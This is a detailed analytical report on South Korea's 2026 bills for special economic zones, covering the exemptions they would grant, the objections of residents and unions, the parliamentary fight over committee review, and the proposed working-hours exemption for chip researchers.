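Companies do ask for special terms. At a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry forum on 2 July, Shin Seung-kyu, a Hyundai Motor Group executive, said the group's plan for hydrogen, an AI data centre and robot manufacturing at Saemangeum needed deregulation through a mega zone, a robot cluster and an industrial complex supplied entirely with renewable power (이, 2026, *"AI 시대 성장 해법은 메가특구"… 규제혁신 필요성 한목소리*). But this request doesn't show that the investment depends on those terms, because a company would ask for better terms even if it was willing to go without them.

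Some building has started without the law. On 12 November Lee attended a groundbreaking ceremony for the Chungcheong projects at Samsung's Onyang campus in Asan and said that change was becoming visible, Newsway reported. Supporters of the law can fairly reply that this was an easy case, because Chungcheong borders the capital region and Samsung was expanding on a site it already had. Gwangju is much farther away and has no comparable chip plant.

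### One law and a choice for the regions

Lee complained in August that barriers between ministries could delay or discourage investment. The government plans to address this by gathering the exemptions scattered across ministries into one law.

Letting regions choose exemptions has two advantages over changing the rules nationwide. Local governments and companies know better than a ministry in Sejong which rule is holding up a particular project. And if an exemption turns out badly, the harm stays inside the zones that chose it. Lee Hyung-hee, a vice-chair of the Seoul chamber of commerce, told the July forum that AI needed a "laboratory" in which companies could try many things. Such experiments are useful only if somebody records the results, so this is a better argument for time limits and published evaluations than for permanent exemptions.

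Regional governments are keen to take part. South Jeolla and Gwangju, which have merged into a single special city, announced a joint regulatory committee in July to make the area a leading "deregulated region". The 25-member committee will examine exemptions for local industries such as AI, chips and energy, iNews24 reported. Its legal basis is the act that created the merged city, so the region can seek lighter local rules even without the zone law.

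### Competitiveness or balance

Supporters of the law do not fully agree on its purpose. When the government presented the zones in April, it gave them two aims, reviving regional economies and fostering strategic industries, according to Financial News' *If the U.S. Has MAGA, We Will Have MEGA* (2026). A plant in a struggling province serves both aims if it can compete there. But when the best site for an industry is not in the region that most needs jobs, one aim has to take priority over the other.

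Lee has stressed competitiveness at some times and regional growth at others. On 2 July the president said the megaprojects were the only way to win the AI-driven fourth industrial revolution, not a "favour" to the provinces. In October Lee called them a way to break the cycle of concentration in the capital and decline elsewhere. The Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, puts competitiveness first. It said the zones would succeed through "speed" and "flexibility", and its list of essential measures began with the working-hours exemption. The chamber of commerce puts more weight on whether companies and skilled people settle in the regions.

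DPK members have the same disagreement. When the party's special committee on the megaprojects first met on 31 August, Kim Min-seok said that the plan now included northern Gyeonggi and the part of Gangwon along the border with North Korea, 라 reported. Kim also hoped that each region would become "mega", as "Mega Chungcheong" or "Mega Jeonbuk". At the same meeting, Lee Un-ju warned against handing out projects one by one and dividing the budget among the regions. She wanted a national strategy that set out which technologies to protect and where each industry should go.

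Both have a point. Northern Gyeonggi is poorer than the rest of the province, partly because military restrictions limit building there, but it belongs to the capital region that the plan is meant to relieve. Every extra area also spreads the same engineers, power lines and public money more thinly. But a law that helped only two or three regions would have trouble passing, since members from other regions would have to explain their votes at home. The government's target of at least one zone in every region by mid-2027 is closer to Kim's approach, and it carries the risk that Lee Un-ju described.

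Other supporters doubt that companies mainly need exemptions. At the July forum Bae Young, a professor at the university POSTECH, warned of "relocation in name only", in which staff keep their homes near Seoul and commute. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, said that companies would not move to a region or start up there without steady demand for their products. Hong Sa-heum of the Korea Research Institute for Human Settlements feared that the AI industry could deepen the concentration around Seoul, and proposed giving the provinces priority and more generous support. Kwon Jin-woo of the Gyeonggi Research Institute, which serves a province in the capital region, agreed with supporting the provinces but opposed restricting the capital region.

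Lee Jung-hee, a professor at Chung-Ang University, cited Austin, Texas, as a success story at the forum. Its economy roughly tripled in real terms in the twenty years after 2002. Lee credited tax breaks, university research and a semiconductor fund, among other things, so the example supports the financial half of the government's package better than it supports the 320 exemptions.

Ministers also differ on the labour exemptions. Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, told lawmakers on 22 October that the law should include them, but said the labour ministry thought they needed social consensus first, according to Newsway.

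### What the facts could settle

Researchers can test whether rival countries build faster by comparing the time similar plants take from site selection to the first chips. They can also measure how much of any gap comes from permits. The case for the law depends on that share being large. Lee said on 10 August that land and infrastructure mattered most at this stage. A faster building permit will not open a plant any sooner if an airfield must first be moved or a power line connected.

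The overlap between existing zones is the easiest premise to check, although the government has not yet counted it. The importance of time is harder to measure. Evidence from past chip generations can show how much latecomers lost, but it cannot prove that the next year is decisive. If South Korea has to give up some growth for a better regional balance, how much it should give up is a political choice.

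Researchers could in principle test the claim that companies need unusual terms to leave Seoul. They would compare earlier zones with similar places that had none. Lee has proposed judging reform by the investment, start-ups and jobs it creates. That is a better measure than the number of rules changed, as long as evaluators leave out what would have come anyway. This will be difficult for the largest investment, because Samsung and SK hynix pledged the Gwangju plants on 29 June, the same day the government promised the law.

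## The case against: residents, environment and public services

On 10 November 2026, seven political parties and more than 80 civil groups gathered outside the National Assembly to demand the withdrawal of the zone law. They included the Rebuilding Korea Party, the Progressive Party, the Justice Party, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, which has more than a million members. The participants said the law used regional development as a pretext for favours to conglomerates, and they called for a new policy that would start from the rights and needs of local residents.

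In July, climate, farming, health and labour groups condemned the megaprojects as a "development rampage", the news site Pressian reported. About 120 groups formed a joint campaign against the law in September, and it had 134 members by 27 October, according to 가원. The unions object most to the labour provisions. Objections about the environment, health, schools and housing have received less attention, although several apply to all or most of the bills.

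### What companies and residents would each get

Critics mainly argue that the law would guarantee benefits to companies but not to residents. A company in a zone could rely on its exemptions and go to court if a government office ignored them. Residents would get jobs, customers for their shops and local tax revenue only if the investment turned out as hoped. On 10 November, a co-leader of the Green Party asked what investor would ever leave the profits to somebody else. According to 김, the government's October briefing mentioned no requirement that companies hire local people or build by a certain date in return for an exemption.

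The People's Health Institute, a research group, added in Pressian that the central government and companies hold the real power under a law that is supposedly "led by the regions". The designation procedure partly supports this, because it leaves every decision to the central government.

Kim Min-seok had already given the DPK's answer on 21 October, when he said the law would enable the regions to lead the industries of the future, according to 라. His answer was about regional governments and economies, and did not cover what a household near a plant could insist on. The critics may be exaggerating when they say the law contains no safeguards, because the "supplementary measures" in the DPK's outline could include some.

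The charge that the law favours conglomerates applies much more to some clauses than to others. Few groups besides SK could use the easier rules for holding companies, whereas a small manufacturer could use a higher limit on floor area. Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by attaching conditions to the largest exemptions, such as withdrawing them from a company that does not build.

### The environmental impact assessment

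Three of the DPK's bills, those of Park, Choi and Yoon, would simplify environmental permits, according to a coalition of groups in Gwangju and South Jeolla quoted by the daily Hankyoreh. Residents might then lose some of what environmental impact assessments now give them.

The developer first proposes what to study, and a council that includes experts and a residents' representative discusses the proposal. Consultants then survey the site, often through all four seasons, because some birds and fish are there for only part of the year. The developer publishes a draft, which residents can normally inspect for 20 to 60 days, and holds a meeting to explain it. If at least 30 residents ask for a public hearing, the developer must hold one. The environment ministry then reviews the final report, normally within 45 days, and may ask for changes. Time the developer spends supplying missing information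 doesn't count towards the 45 days.

The government has not said which of these stages it would shorten. Halving the ministry's review would save developers about three weeks, which is very little compared with the time it takes to build a chip complex. Any large saving would have to come from shorter surveys, less time for residents to comment, or merging stages. A shorter survey could miss a season, and a shorter comment period would be especially hard on residents, who must find their own experts to check a report of several hundred pages.

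A merger could also reduce residents' influence over where a project is built. Large developments often need a strategic assessment, which examines the plan and its location, and later an assessment of the project itself. If the law combined them, residents would comment once instead of twice, possibly after the government had chosen the site. This has in effect already happened in Gwangju, where the government chose the airfield too quickly to assess the location first.

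Deemed permits could also reduce public consultation. Some permits require the authorities to consult the public before they decide. Under South Korea's General Act on Public Administration, deemed permits skip this step unless a law expressly keeps it. An office that does not reply within 20 days also counts as having agreed. A resident who would have commented on a change to the local land-use plan could therefore lose the chance to do so, even if the rules on environmental assessments stayed the same. The zone law could prevent this by listing the consultations that must still take place.

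Residents could still sue after a shorter assessment, because South Korean courts presume that people who live inside the assessed area have a sufficient interest to challenge an approval. But the courts rarely cancel an approval over a poor assessment, and generally do so only if it was so inadequate that it amounted to no assessment at all. Residents therefore have their best chance of changing a project before it is approved, during the period that the government wants to shorten.

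가원 argues that assessments exist because people fought for them in places where the state put nuclear plants and transmission towers. In her view, the procedures have never fully protected residents, but they let people ask whether a project is necessary and who will bear the damage.

The best-known example of a rushed environmental assessment in South Korea is the Four Rivers project, in which the state dredged the country's main rivers and built 16 weirs between 2009 and 2012. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, reported in 2018 that the environment ministry had planned to finish each assessment in two to three months, although the main assessment usually took about ten months. It also found that the ministry had removed or toned down warnings about algae after a request from the president's office. Large algal blooms later appeared on some of the rivers. The case shows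 how a deadline set from above can weaken an assessment, and Lee is now also pressing officials for speed. It is less relevant to chip plants because their builders can treat wastewater and change the design, and one notorious case cannot show how often quick assessments go wrong.

Lee has so far answered environmental objections only by calling for "careful consideration" on 23 October. The opinion article 전자신문's *[ET시론] 환경영향평가, 규제가 아닌 기술로 돌아가야* (2026) argues that environmental impact assessment should go back to being a technique instead of a regulation. It also calls transferring the ministry's review powers to regional governments an important task. The transfer would put the decision closer to the people affected, but a province that had competed for a chip plant would then judge the harm the plant might do.

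Groups in Incheon pointed out in mid-November that the bills would support industries that use a lot of electricity without setting them greenhouse gas targets or requiring them to save power, 서울신문 reported. They also objected that the provisions on residents' participation and environmental assessment were too weak. Lawmakers could add such requirements and still create the zones. Companies would probably object that new requirements defeat the purpose of a law meant to reduce their burdens.

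### The names of chemicals

The provision that would let companies keep the names of hazardous chemicals secret recalls an earlier dispute over illness among chip workers. In 2007 Hwang Yu-mi, a 22-year-old who had worked at a Samsung chip plant, died of leukaemia. Her father and other campaigners founded the group Banolim (반올림), which spent more than a decade seeking recognition for sick workers. The campaigners often struggled to prove what workers had handled, partly because companies treated the information as a trade secret. Samsung apologised and agreed to pay compensation in 2018.

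Since 2021, companies have needed the labour ministry's approval to withhold a chemical's name from a safety data sheet, and they must provide a substitute name. 가원 does not explain whether this approval would still apply in a zone. The provision might change little if it did, but if companies could decide for themselves, workers and doctors would have no independent check on claims of secrecy.

No sponsor appears to have answered this objection directly. An unchecked right to conceal a toxic substance is hard to reconcile with Lee's wish to keep the rules that protect life and safety. A competitor might learn something from the exact recipe of a process, but lawmakers can protect the recipe and still let doctors and emergency crews know which toxic substances are on the site.

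### Clinical trials and hospitals

The first of the two health provisions that 윤 found in all five bills would allow decentralised clinical trials (분산형 임상시험). Patients in these trials do some of what would ordinarily require a hospital visit from home, by speaking to a doctor over video, wearing a sensor or having a nurse visit them. They often receive the experimental medicine at home too. This could make it possible to take part for someone in a provincial town who would otherwise have to travel to a large hospital in Seoul every few weeks.

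Pharmacists want the provision withdrawn because they fear for the safety of patients and medicines. Their reasoning is clearer in a related dispute about telemedicine, which the news site iNews24 covered in September. South Korea's permanent rules for remote consultations, which take effect on 24 December 2026, will let only five groups of patients receive medicine at home, including people on islands and people with registered disabilities. The government wants to extend this to everyone who uses telemedicine. Kwon Young-hee, president of the Korean Pharmaceutical Association, replied that handing over medicine is part of treatment and that the country still has no public system for sending prescriptions safely. Without one, she argued, patients could forge prescriptions or misuse drugs.

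Pharmacies also stand to lose customers, although this doesn't make the safety argument wrong. A telemedicine industry council commissioned a survey of 2,066 people, all of whom already used telemedicine. Of these, 87.5 per cent wanted wider home delivery, and nearly a quarter had at some point failed to get their medicine at all.

These arguments apply only partly to clinical trials. A trial has a written protocol, an ethics committee and staff who keep in touch with the patients, so forged prescriptions are unlikely. But doctors know less about an experimental drug, and over video they may miss an early side effect that they would notice in person. The provision would be easier to defend if it required patients to receive the first doses in a hospital and excluded riskier drugs from home trials. Supporters expect it to make South Korean biotechnology more competitive, but that does not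 address the pharmacists' objections.

The second provision would let the authorities designate medical institutions to treat foreigners, with the aim of making the zones easier for foreign engineers and their families to live in. 윤's article describes only who the patients would be, although the term in its headline, "foreigner hospitals" (외국인 병원), could suggest foreign ownership. According to 전자신문, the health ministry was also discussing with Samsung Medical Center in June remote consultations for foreign patients, while preparing strict limits on telemedicine for Koreans.

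Critics are more worried about for-profit hospitals, which the Park bill would make possible, according to Hankyoreh. In most of South Korea, only doctors, public bodies and non-profit organisations may run a hospital, and every hospital must accept patients on the national health insurance. Foreign investors may open for-profit hospitals in free economic zones and on Jeju, and these hospitals do not have to join the insurance system. Opponents fear that such hospitals would draw doctors away with higher pay and that insured patients would wait longer as a result. This would matter most in provincial towns that already have too few doctors.

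Keeping such a hospital small and separate can be difficult, as Jeju found. In 2018 the province licensed a Chinese-owned hospital on condition that it treat only foreigners. The owner sued for the right to treat Koreans as well, the province cancelled the licence, and the hospital never opened. A zone law that limited a designated institution to foreign patients would need to state that limit explicitly, rather than leave it to a licence condition.

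Another change in the government's October package could affect many more patients. As 김 reported, researchers would no longer need an ethics committee's review to study anonymized medical records. Patients could also give a single broad consent for further uses of data that hospitals have already collected. These measures are part of the government's wider biotechnology plans and do not seem to depend on the zones.

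### Schools and flats

Hankyoreh also reported that the Park bill would open the way to "aristocratic schools" (귀족학교). Koreans use this pejorative term, which is not a legal category, for private schools that select their pupils or charge very high fees, such as the international schools on Jeju, which cost tens of millions of won a year. The bill's critics have not said which schools could open or whom they could admit.

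Those details would determine how much harm such schools could do. A school for the children of foreign engineers would take few pupils from existing schools. A selective school for Korean children could draw the strongest pupils and teachers from the surrounding area, and families who moved to the zone would have less reason to care about the public schools. Lee Un-ju wants to attract workers with looser education rules, which explains why a zone might need better schools but not why they would have to be exclusive. The DPK does not appear to have replied to the objection itself.

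The plan to reserve flats for employees of the zone's companies resembles an earlier South Korean scheme that went badly. Civil servants who moved to Sejong had their own quota of flats, which often rose sharply in value. In 2021 it emerged that dozens of employees of a customs agency had obtained flats there even though the agency never moved. The government abolished the quota that year.

A zone law could avoid a repeat by requiring buyers to live in the flat for several years and to sell it back if their employer did not move to the zone. A quota would take little from other residents in the many provincial cities with unsold new flats. It would matter more in a popular new district beside a chip plant, where prices are likely to rise. The government has not said how it would compensate local people who lose their place in the queue.

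### Those who want the zones but not the bills

Some opponents would accept a different law. On 25 November about 80 groups in Gwangju and South Jeolla, where the largest chip investment is planned, formed an alliance named for its two aims of stopping the DPK's law and building a chip zone that benefits the region. According to Hankyoreh, the groups said they had welcomed the chip project but the bills had turned it into "poisoned food". The local branches of four parties joined them. The alliance plans to meet lawmakers, put public questions to the Blue House, the DPK and the mayor, and collect 10,000 signatures before taking its protest to Seoul.

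Cho Kuk, who heads the Rebuilding Korea Party's policy institute, made a similar argument on 21 October. He fully supported a zone for the Honam chip cluster but objected to the "dangerous" exemptions, according to NewsTomato. He was speaking mainly about working hours. The Gwangju alliance has broader objections, because it says the DPK bills without labour provisions still contain most of the clauses it considers harmful. The DPK could therefore drop the working-hours exemption, pass something like the Choi bill and still face opposition in the region it most wants to help.

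The DPK has offered these critics a discussion. Han Byung-do, its floor leader, said on 20 October that the party would set no deadline and would allow "sufficient deliberation and debate" (Jung, 2026, *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). The next day, Kim Min-seok called the law the party's top priority for the regular session, which ends in early December. Han's promise mainly concerned working hours, and neither leader offered to remove any specific clause on the environment, health or schools.

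### Those who reject the whole plan

Other opponents think no change to the text would be enough. 가원 argues that deleting a few of the 320 exemptions would not solve the problem, because the state would still be giving one group of industries first claim on land, water, power and public money. She adds that regional governments have spent some twenty years competing for investors by lowering standards, and that the capital has become more dominant. This is a serious objection to the theory behind the zones, but it does not prove that they failed, since the provinces might have declined faster without them.

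An alliance of environmental groups demanded on 25 November that the government reassess all its large development projects. According to Hankyoreh, the alliance said officials had neglected to examine whether the projects were necessary, how large they should be and what burden they would place on residents. It also called for common standards for every ministry and a halt to work that does lasting damage, such as felling forests and filling in wetlands or sea. The government's monthly meetings on the megaprojects are instead meant to get them built sooner.

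The day after the announcement in June, climate groups estimated that the first 8.4 gigawatts of data centres would add 85 million tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2035, iNews24 reported. This must be a total over several years, because even coal plants would not emit that much in one year to supply them. Over six years it would average about 14 million tonnes a year, or roughly 2 per cent of South Korea's current emissions, which is substantial for one type of building in a country that has promised deep cuts. The bills' closest response to this concern is that all five provide for special renewable energy sites, but creating these sites does not oblige data centres to buy the power they produce.

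## The opposition's case and the dispute over who reviews the bills

Most of the law's critics think it gives companies too much. The conservative People Power Party (PPP), the main opposition, supports the most disputed exemption, which would free some highly paid researchers from the 52-hour limit on weekly working hours, and wants to extend it beyond the zones. The party's main complaint is about how the DPK has handled the bills.

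### What the PPP wants

In September a PPP member of the Assembly's trade committee told NewsTomato that it was absurd to exempt only the zones from the 52-hour limit when the limit was leaving many workplaces short of staff. The PPP wants the exemption to cover research staff in every industry. The same lawmaker suggested adding to the Occupational Safety and Health Act, presumably to protect people who would work longer hours.

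The party repeated its demand on 20 October, the day of the Park bill. Financial News noted that the DPK had met similar union resistance over an earlier special act on chips. On 22 October the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, backed the labour exemptions in response to a question from the PPP's Cho Ji-yeon, Newsway reported. On this point the PPP is closer to the minister than many DPK lawmakers are. The PPP does not appear to have said whether it would vote for a law that exempted researchers only in the zones.

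Regional interests give the PPP reasons both to oppose the law and to support it. Its heartland, Yeongnam, would get the smallest share of the planned investment, and the DPK's heartland, Honam, would get the largest. According to Financial News, the DPK seems to have dropped the name "mega zone" partly to avoid being accused of favouring Honam. But Yeongnam would get zones too, and companies are already building there, so PPP members from the region have little reason to want the law to fail.

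### The charge of "committee shopping"

Each standing committee of the National Assembly oversees particular ministries and normally reviews the bills that concern them. The trade committee, chaired by Kim Sung-won of the PPP, oversees the trade and industry ministry. The National Policy Committee, chaired by Yoo Dong-soo of the DPK, oversees the prime minister's office. A chair sets the dates and agenda of meetings in consultation with the parties' lead members, and can therefore delay a bill even without the votes to defeat it.

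On 4 September the DPK's committee on the megaprojects held its first formal meeting with the government about the law. Yoo attended and explained what the law would contain, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판. Afterwards the DPK spokesperson Park Kyung-mee told reporters that the National Policy Committee should review the bill, because the prime minister's office would run the scheme and the prime minister would have to approve each zone.

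PPP members of the trade committee objected on 7 September. They called the plan "committee shopping", 서울신문 reported, meaning that the DPK was avoiding a committee with an opposition chair and taking the bill to one it chaired itself. They argued that the trade committee should review the bill because the trade and industry ministry was the lead ministry. The news agency Newspim reported that Kim Sung-won and his colleagues also wanted the DPK to stop moving a related bill on industrial sites powered by renewable energy.

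The procedure for designating a zone supports both sides. The prime minister approves the zone, as the DPK says, but the trade and industry minister designates it. The exemptions come from many ministries, and settling disputes among them is a job for the prime minister's office. The National Assembly Act lets the speaker choose a committee when responsibility is unclear and the parties cannot agree, so the DPK's choice of committee was probably lawful.

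NewsTomato concluded that the DPK wanted to avoid a committee where the opposition could slow the bill, since it aimed to pass the bill by the end of the year. The paper added that the government's falling approval ratings made a success more urgent. Financial News later reported that the bill had originally been classed as the trade committee's business, and that the DPK justified the change by saying the bill was mainly about deregulation. The original classification makes it harder to believe that the bill's subject alone determined the choice of committee.

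The move also had a drawback for the DPK. A trade committee official told Financial News that some of industry's requests had dropped out of the bill. Chung Jin-wook, a DPK member of that committee, planned to put several of these requests, including cheaper electricity for companies in the zones, into his own bill. Chung had not sponsored any of the five bills before the Assembly on 26 November.

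### From the Park bill to the walkout

At the September meeting Kwon Chil-seung, a vice-chair of the DPK's committee, said that the two parties' policy committees had promised to meet regularly and that this would help build broad agreement. The DPK had not yet settled its own position on the labour provisions. It missed its September target for a bill and introduced the Park bill on 20 October and the Choi bill on 21 October. That day Kim Min-seok, the DPK's leader, reportedly urged the opposition to actively help pass the law quickly.

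By early November the DPK had a new proposal, which was to have the bills reviewed by a special committee, a temporary body that the Assembly sets up for one task. The bills touched on the work of the National Policy Committee, the trade committee and the committee for climate, energy, environment and labour, and the DPK wanted a single body to settle the disputed points.

The Assembly's steering committee took up the proposal on 3 November, and its PPP members walked out just before the vote. 헤럴드경제 reported that Kim Mi-ae of the PPP said nobody had explained the plan to the opposition or discussed it with them, and called this "not cooperation but an order". If Kim is right, the regular meetings promised in September either had not happened or had not covered the special committee. Another PPP member, Yoon Yong-geun, said the party had heard of the vote only the evening before.

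Yoon also listed what the new committee would have to examine: exemptions covering industry, labour, the environment, land and tax, and a great deal of public money. This description is fair, as the DPK's proposal has about 40 support measures, compulsory liability insurance and rules against property speculation besides the roughly 320 exemptions, according to Financial News. But the law's breadth is also the best argument for a special committee, because no standing committee covers all these subjects.

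Park Kyun-taek answered for the DPK that timing was crucial in chips and that splitting the review among committees would waste the "golden time". Choi Soo-jin of the PPP replied that the party objected to how the DPK was setting up the committee, not to advanced industry or regulatory reform. Choi also complained about the committee's membership, which would give the DPK the chair and ten of the 18 seats, the PPP six, and smaller parties and independents two.

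The numbers are not unusual. The PPP and its sister party won 108 of the Assembly's 300 seats in 2024, which is equivalent to six or seven out of 18. The DPK would have outnumbered the PPP on the trade committee too. The PPP did lose the chair, and with it some control over the timetable.

### The vote of 5 November

The full Assembly approved the special committee two days later by 145 votes to 10, with 8 abstentions, according to iNews24. The committee's term runs until 31 January 2027. It will also deal with the special sites for renewable energy and is supposed to combine the related bills, Newspim reported.

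Only 163 members took part, so most of the PPP must have stayed away. Some of the 18 who voted against or abstained therefore probably came from the smaller parties or the DPK. The Rebuilding Korea Party's floor leader joined the protest against the law five days later.

The PPP then declined to name its six members and insisted that the standing committees review the bills. When 정 checked on 26 November, all five bills were still awaiting referral, and the special committee had neither a full membership nor a schedule.

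That was the 150th day after the announcement of the investment plan. The DPK and the government took 113 of those days to produce the first bill. Another 16 days passed before the Assembly created the special committee, which then waited 21 days for members. The PPP can fairly be blamed for part of the last three weeks, but most of the delay came before there was a committee to boycott.

The PPP also cannot block the committee indefinitely by withholding names, because the National Assembly Act allows the speaker to appoint members if a party does not propose them in time. Speaker Park Byeong-seug did this in June 2020, when he assigned members of the PPP's predecessor to committees against their will. The present speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, could do the same, but that would confirm the PPP's complaint that the DPK is forcing the law through. PPP members already accuse Cho, who came from the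 DPK, of siding with it.

### Can the DPK pass the law alone?

The DPK has enough seats to win an ordinary vote without the PPP. On 6 November the Assembly voted 167 to 1 to pass an unrelated bill for a special counsel to investigate alleged fabricated indictments of Lee and others. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes special counsel bill on alleged fabricated indictments* (2026) reports that the PPP first held a filibuster, an unlimited debate meant to delay the vote, and then boycotted the vote.

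The Assembly can vote to end a filibuster after 24 hours, but this takes three-fifths of all members, or 180 if every seat is filled. The DPK needs help from smaller parties to reach that number. Most of these are to its left, and one of them, the Rebuilding Korea Party, objects to the working-hours exemption. If the DPK kept the exemption, it might lose the allies it needs to end a filibuster, but the PPP would have less reason to hold one.

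Without those allies, the DPK could still wait out a filibuster, which ends when the session ends. The Assembly must then vote on the bill at the start of the next session. In 2022, the DPK used a series of very short sessions in this way to pass laws limiting prosecutors' powers.

The PPP also has other ways to cause delay in committee. A third of a committee's members can normally send a disputed bill to a six-member mediation panel for up to 90 days. The PPP's six seats are exactly a third of the special committee, but the party would have to name members to fill them. Even then the delay might be short, because a panel can finish early if four of its six members agree. In April 2022, a panel finished within minutes after a lawmaker left the DPK and took one of the seats meant for other parties. The Constitutional Court later found that the committee had violated PPP members' rights, but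 it let the law stand.

The DPK also chairs the legislation and judiciary committee. PPP members announced on 9 November that they would boycott all its proceedings in protest at the special counsel bill, according to The Korea Times' *PPP boycotts judiciary committee proceedings over special counsel bill* (2026). If the boycott lasts, the zone bill might pass through the committee faster but with less scrutiny. That would matter because the committee checks bills for conflicts with other laws, and the zone bill contains hundreds of exemptions from them.

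The DPK can pass the law over the PPP's objections, but it would need help from other lawmakers or more time if the PPP filibusters. The DPK's internal disagreement about working hours is the bigger obstacle, and the party would find it awkward to break Han Byung-do's promise to set no deadline while the unions still object.

### What must happen before a zone exists

The bills still need referral, a public hearing and votes in the special committee, the legislation and judiciary committee and the full Assembly. A bill for an entirely new law normally has to wait 20 days after referral before a committee takes it up, though the committee can waive this in urgent cases. The bill usually has to wait another five days in the legislation and judiciary committee.

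김 reported that in October the government hoped the bills would pass during the regular session, which ends on 9 December. Even if the speaker had referred them on 27 November, the special committee could not have started reviewing them before 17 December without a waiver. The DPK can call an extraordinary session straight after the regular one, so the law could still be enacted by the end of the year, but only if the committee moves much faster than it has so far.

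The law would take effect on the date specified in its text, and the government needs to have the enforcement decree ready by then. The following dates assume about two weeks between the final vote and promulgation.

| Final vote | Promulgation | In force if the wait is three months | In force if the wait is six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Late December | Late March 2027 | Late June 2027 |
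| 31 December 2026 | Mid-January | Mid-April 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| End of January 2027 | Mid-February | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-August 2027 |

Local governments and companies can formally apply only after that, and reviews, approval and designation must follow. The government's target is one zone per region by the end of June 2027. With a six-month wait, it would almost certainly miss that target even if the Assembly passed the law in the regular session. If the wait were three months and the Assembly voted at the end of January, about six weeks would remain for every application, review and approval.

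South Korea's first regulation-free zones took ten months to set up, which gives an idea of the usual pace. The Assembly passed the law that created them in September 2018, it took effect in April 2019, and the government designated the first seven zones that July. Officials had discussed the plans with the regions beforehand, as they are doing now. At the same pace, a law passed at the end of December 2026 would produce its first zones around the end of October 2027. To meet the June target, the government would have to do the same work in about six months, for zones that cover more industries and need several local governments to agree.

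## Should zone researchers be exempt from the 52-hour week?

The labour provisions have caused more trouble than any other part of the zone law. Yi (2026) reported at the end of July, in *Labor deregulation push for megaproject zones sparks backlash*, that the industry ministry had begun drafting them from business groups' suggestions soon after Lee announced the megaprojects. The four proposals at that time would exempt some researchers from the 52-hour limit, let companies average working hours over a longer period, double the maximum length of a fixed-term contract and open more jobs to agency workers.

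### How long people may work now

South Korea's Labor Standards Act sets a regular week of 40 hours. Employees may agree to up to 12 hours of overtime, which brings the limit to 52. Large companies have had to observe this limit since July 2018, and small ones since July 2021 at the latest. Employers must pay at least one and a half times the normal wage for overtime, and a premium for work at night or on holidays.

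Researchers can already work more than 52 hours in one week in several ways. Under *selective hours*, employees choose when they start and finish, and the limit applies to their average over a set period. The period is at most one month for most jobs and three months for people who develop new products or technologies. If it is longer than a month, they must normally have 11 hours' rest between working days. *Flexible hours* are similar, except that the employer sets the long and short weeks in advance, over a period of up to six months.

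Research jobs also qualify for *discretionary work*. The company and the employees' representative agree on how many hours a job is treated as taking, and only those hours count toward the limit. In exchange, the employer may not tell the researcher how or when to do the work. Samsung Electronics introduced both selective hours and discretionary work in 2018.

The labour minister can also permit extra overtime for special reasons, including some kinds of research, if the employee consents. In March 2025 the ministry created a longer permit for chip research. It runs for up to six months and allows 64 hours a week in the first three months and 60 after that.

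### What the Park bill would change

The exemption would cover people who develop new products or technologies and whose employment income is in the top 3 per cent, according to Jung. Once they and their employer signed an agreement on hours, breaks and days off, including overtime, night and holiday work, the restrictions in the Labor Standards Act would not apply. This would remove much more than the 52-hour limit, because the act guarantees breaks and a weekly day off even to people on discretionary work.

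The government says the plan would extend the averaging period for selective hours from three months to six, 김 reported, while Yi wrote in July that it would go from one month to six. The difference may reflect present law, which sets one maximum period for researchers and another for everyone else. If the final text allows six-month averaging for every job, that change would affect far more people than the exemption.

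An employer can currently keep someone on fixed-term contracts for at most two years, after which the employee counts as permanent. The bill would raise the limit to four years. This would affect technicians and office staff more than the top researchers whom supporters of the law usually have in mind. Little would change for those researchers, because the two-year limit already exempts people with doctorates who work in their field and some highly paid professionals.

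South Korea lets agencies supply workers for 32 kinds of job, but allows them in direct production work at factories only for short periods. Relaxing this rule would let a chip plant staff its production lines with agency workers.

The Park bill apparently doesn't include that last change. Sohn Dong-kyun of the prime minister's office named the exemption, the longer averaging and the longer contracts as the main labour provisions. The business groups listed the same measures when Park introduced the bill, and the two union federations attacked those measures three days later, 권 reported. Jung mentions agency work only as under discussion, although Pressian expected the talks between unions, employers and the government to cover it too.

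Another idea, counting overtime by the month, quarter, half-year or year instead of by the week, has dropped out of public discussion. The government was considering it in August, according to *산업부 장관 "일할 의지 막지 말아야" vs 노동부 장관 "지금도 엄청난 이익* (권, 2026). President Yoon Suk Yeol's government had proposed the same change in March 2023 and backed down within weeks, after critics calculated that it would allow a 69-hour week.

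### One engineer over half a year

Suppose an engineer who tests new memory chips works 65 hours a week before a customer's deadline and 40 in quiet weeks. The table shows what each rule would allow her over 26 weeks.

| Rule | 65-hour weeks allowed | Most hours in 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | None | 1,352 |
| Selective hours, averaged over three months | 6 in each three months | 1,352 |
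| Selective hours, averaged over six months (Park bill) | 12 | 1,352 |
| Chip research permit of 2025 | None, but 13 weeks of 64 hours and 13 of 60 | 1,612 |
| Working-hours exemption (Park bill) | All 26, if the agreement allows it | 1,690 at 65 hours a week, with no legal maximum |

Averaging lets a researcher shift hours between weeks, but it doesn't raise the total she can work. Three months at 52 hours a week come to 676 hours, so she could work six weeks of 65 hours and seven of 40, which total 670. If she put the six 65-hour weeks at the end of one period and six more at the start of the next, she could work 12 in a row. With six-month periods, she could work 24 in a row the same way.

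Under the exemption she could work 338 hours more than averaging allows, which is over eight 40-hour weeks, but only 78 hours more than the chip research permit allows. Chip researchers can already work very long weeks with the ministry's approval. The exemption would mainly spare their employers from having to seek that approval, and it would also remove the upper limit on hours.

An exemption could change the engineer's pay more than her hours. At 65 hours a week, she would work 650 hours of overtime in the half-year. If her normal wage is 50,000 won an hour, present law entitles her to 48.75 million won for that overtime. Under an agreement outside the act, she might receive all, some or none of that, depending on the final text. According to Pressian, Lee said on 23 October that any exemption must assume premium pay for extra hours, and that a law to avoid paying for them would be a step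 backwards.

### How many people the top 3 per cent covers

The National Tax Service counted about 20.85 million wage earners for 2023, so the top 3 per cent would be about 625,000 people. Nearly 7 per cent earned more than 100 million won, which suggests the top 3 per cent begins at around 130 or 140 million won. But most people at that level are managers, doctors, bankers and others who do no research, so the number who could use the exemption is much smaller.

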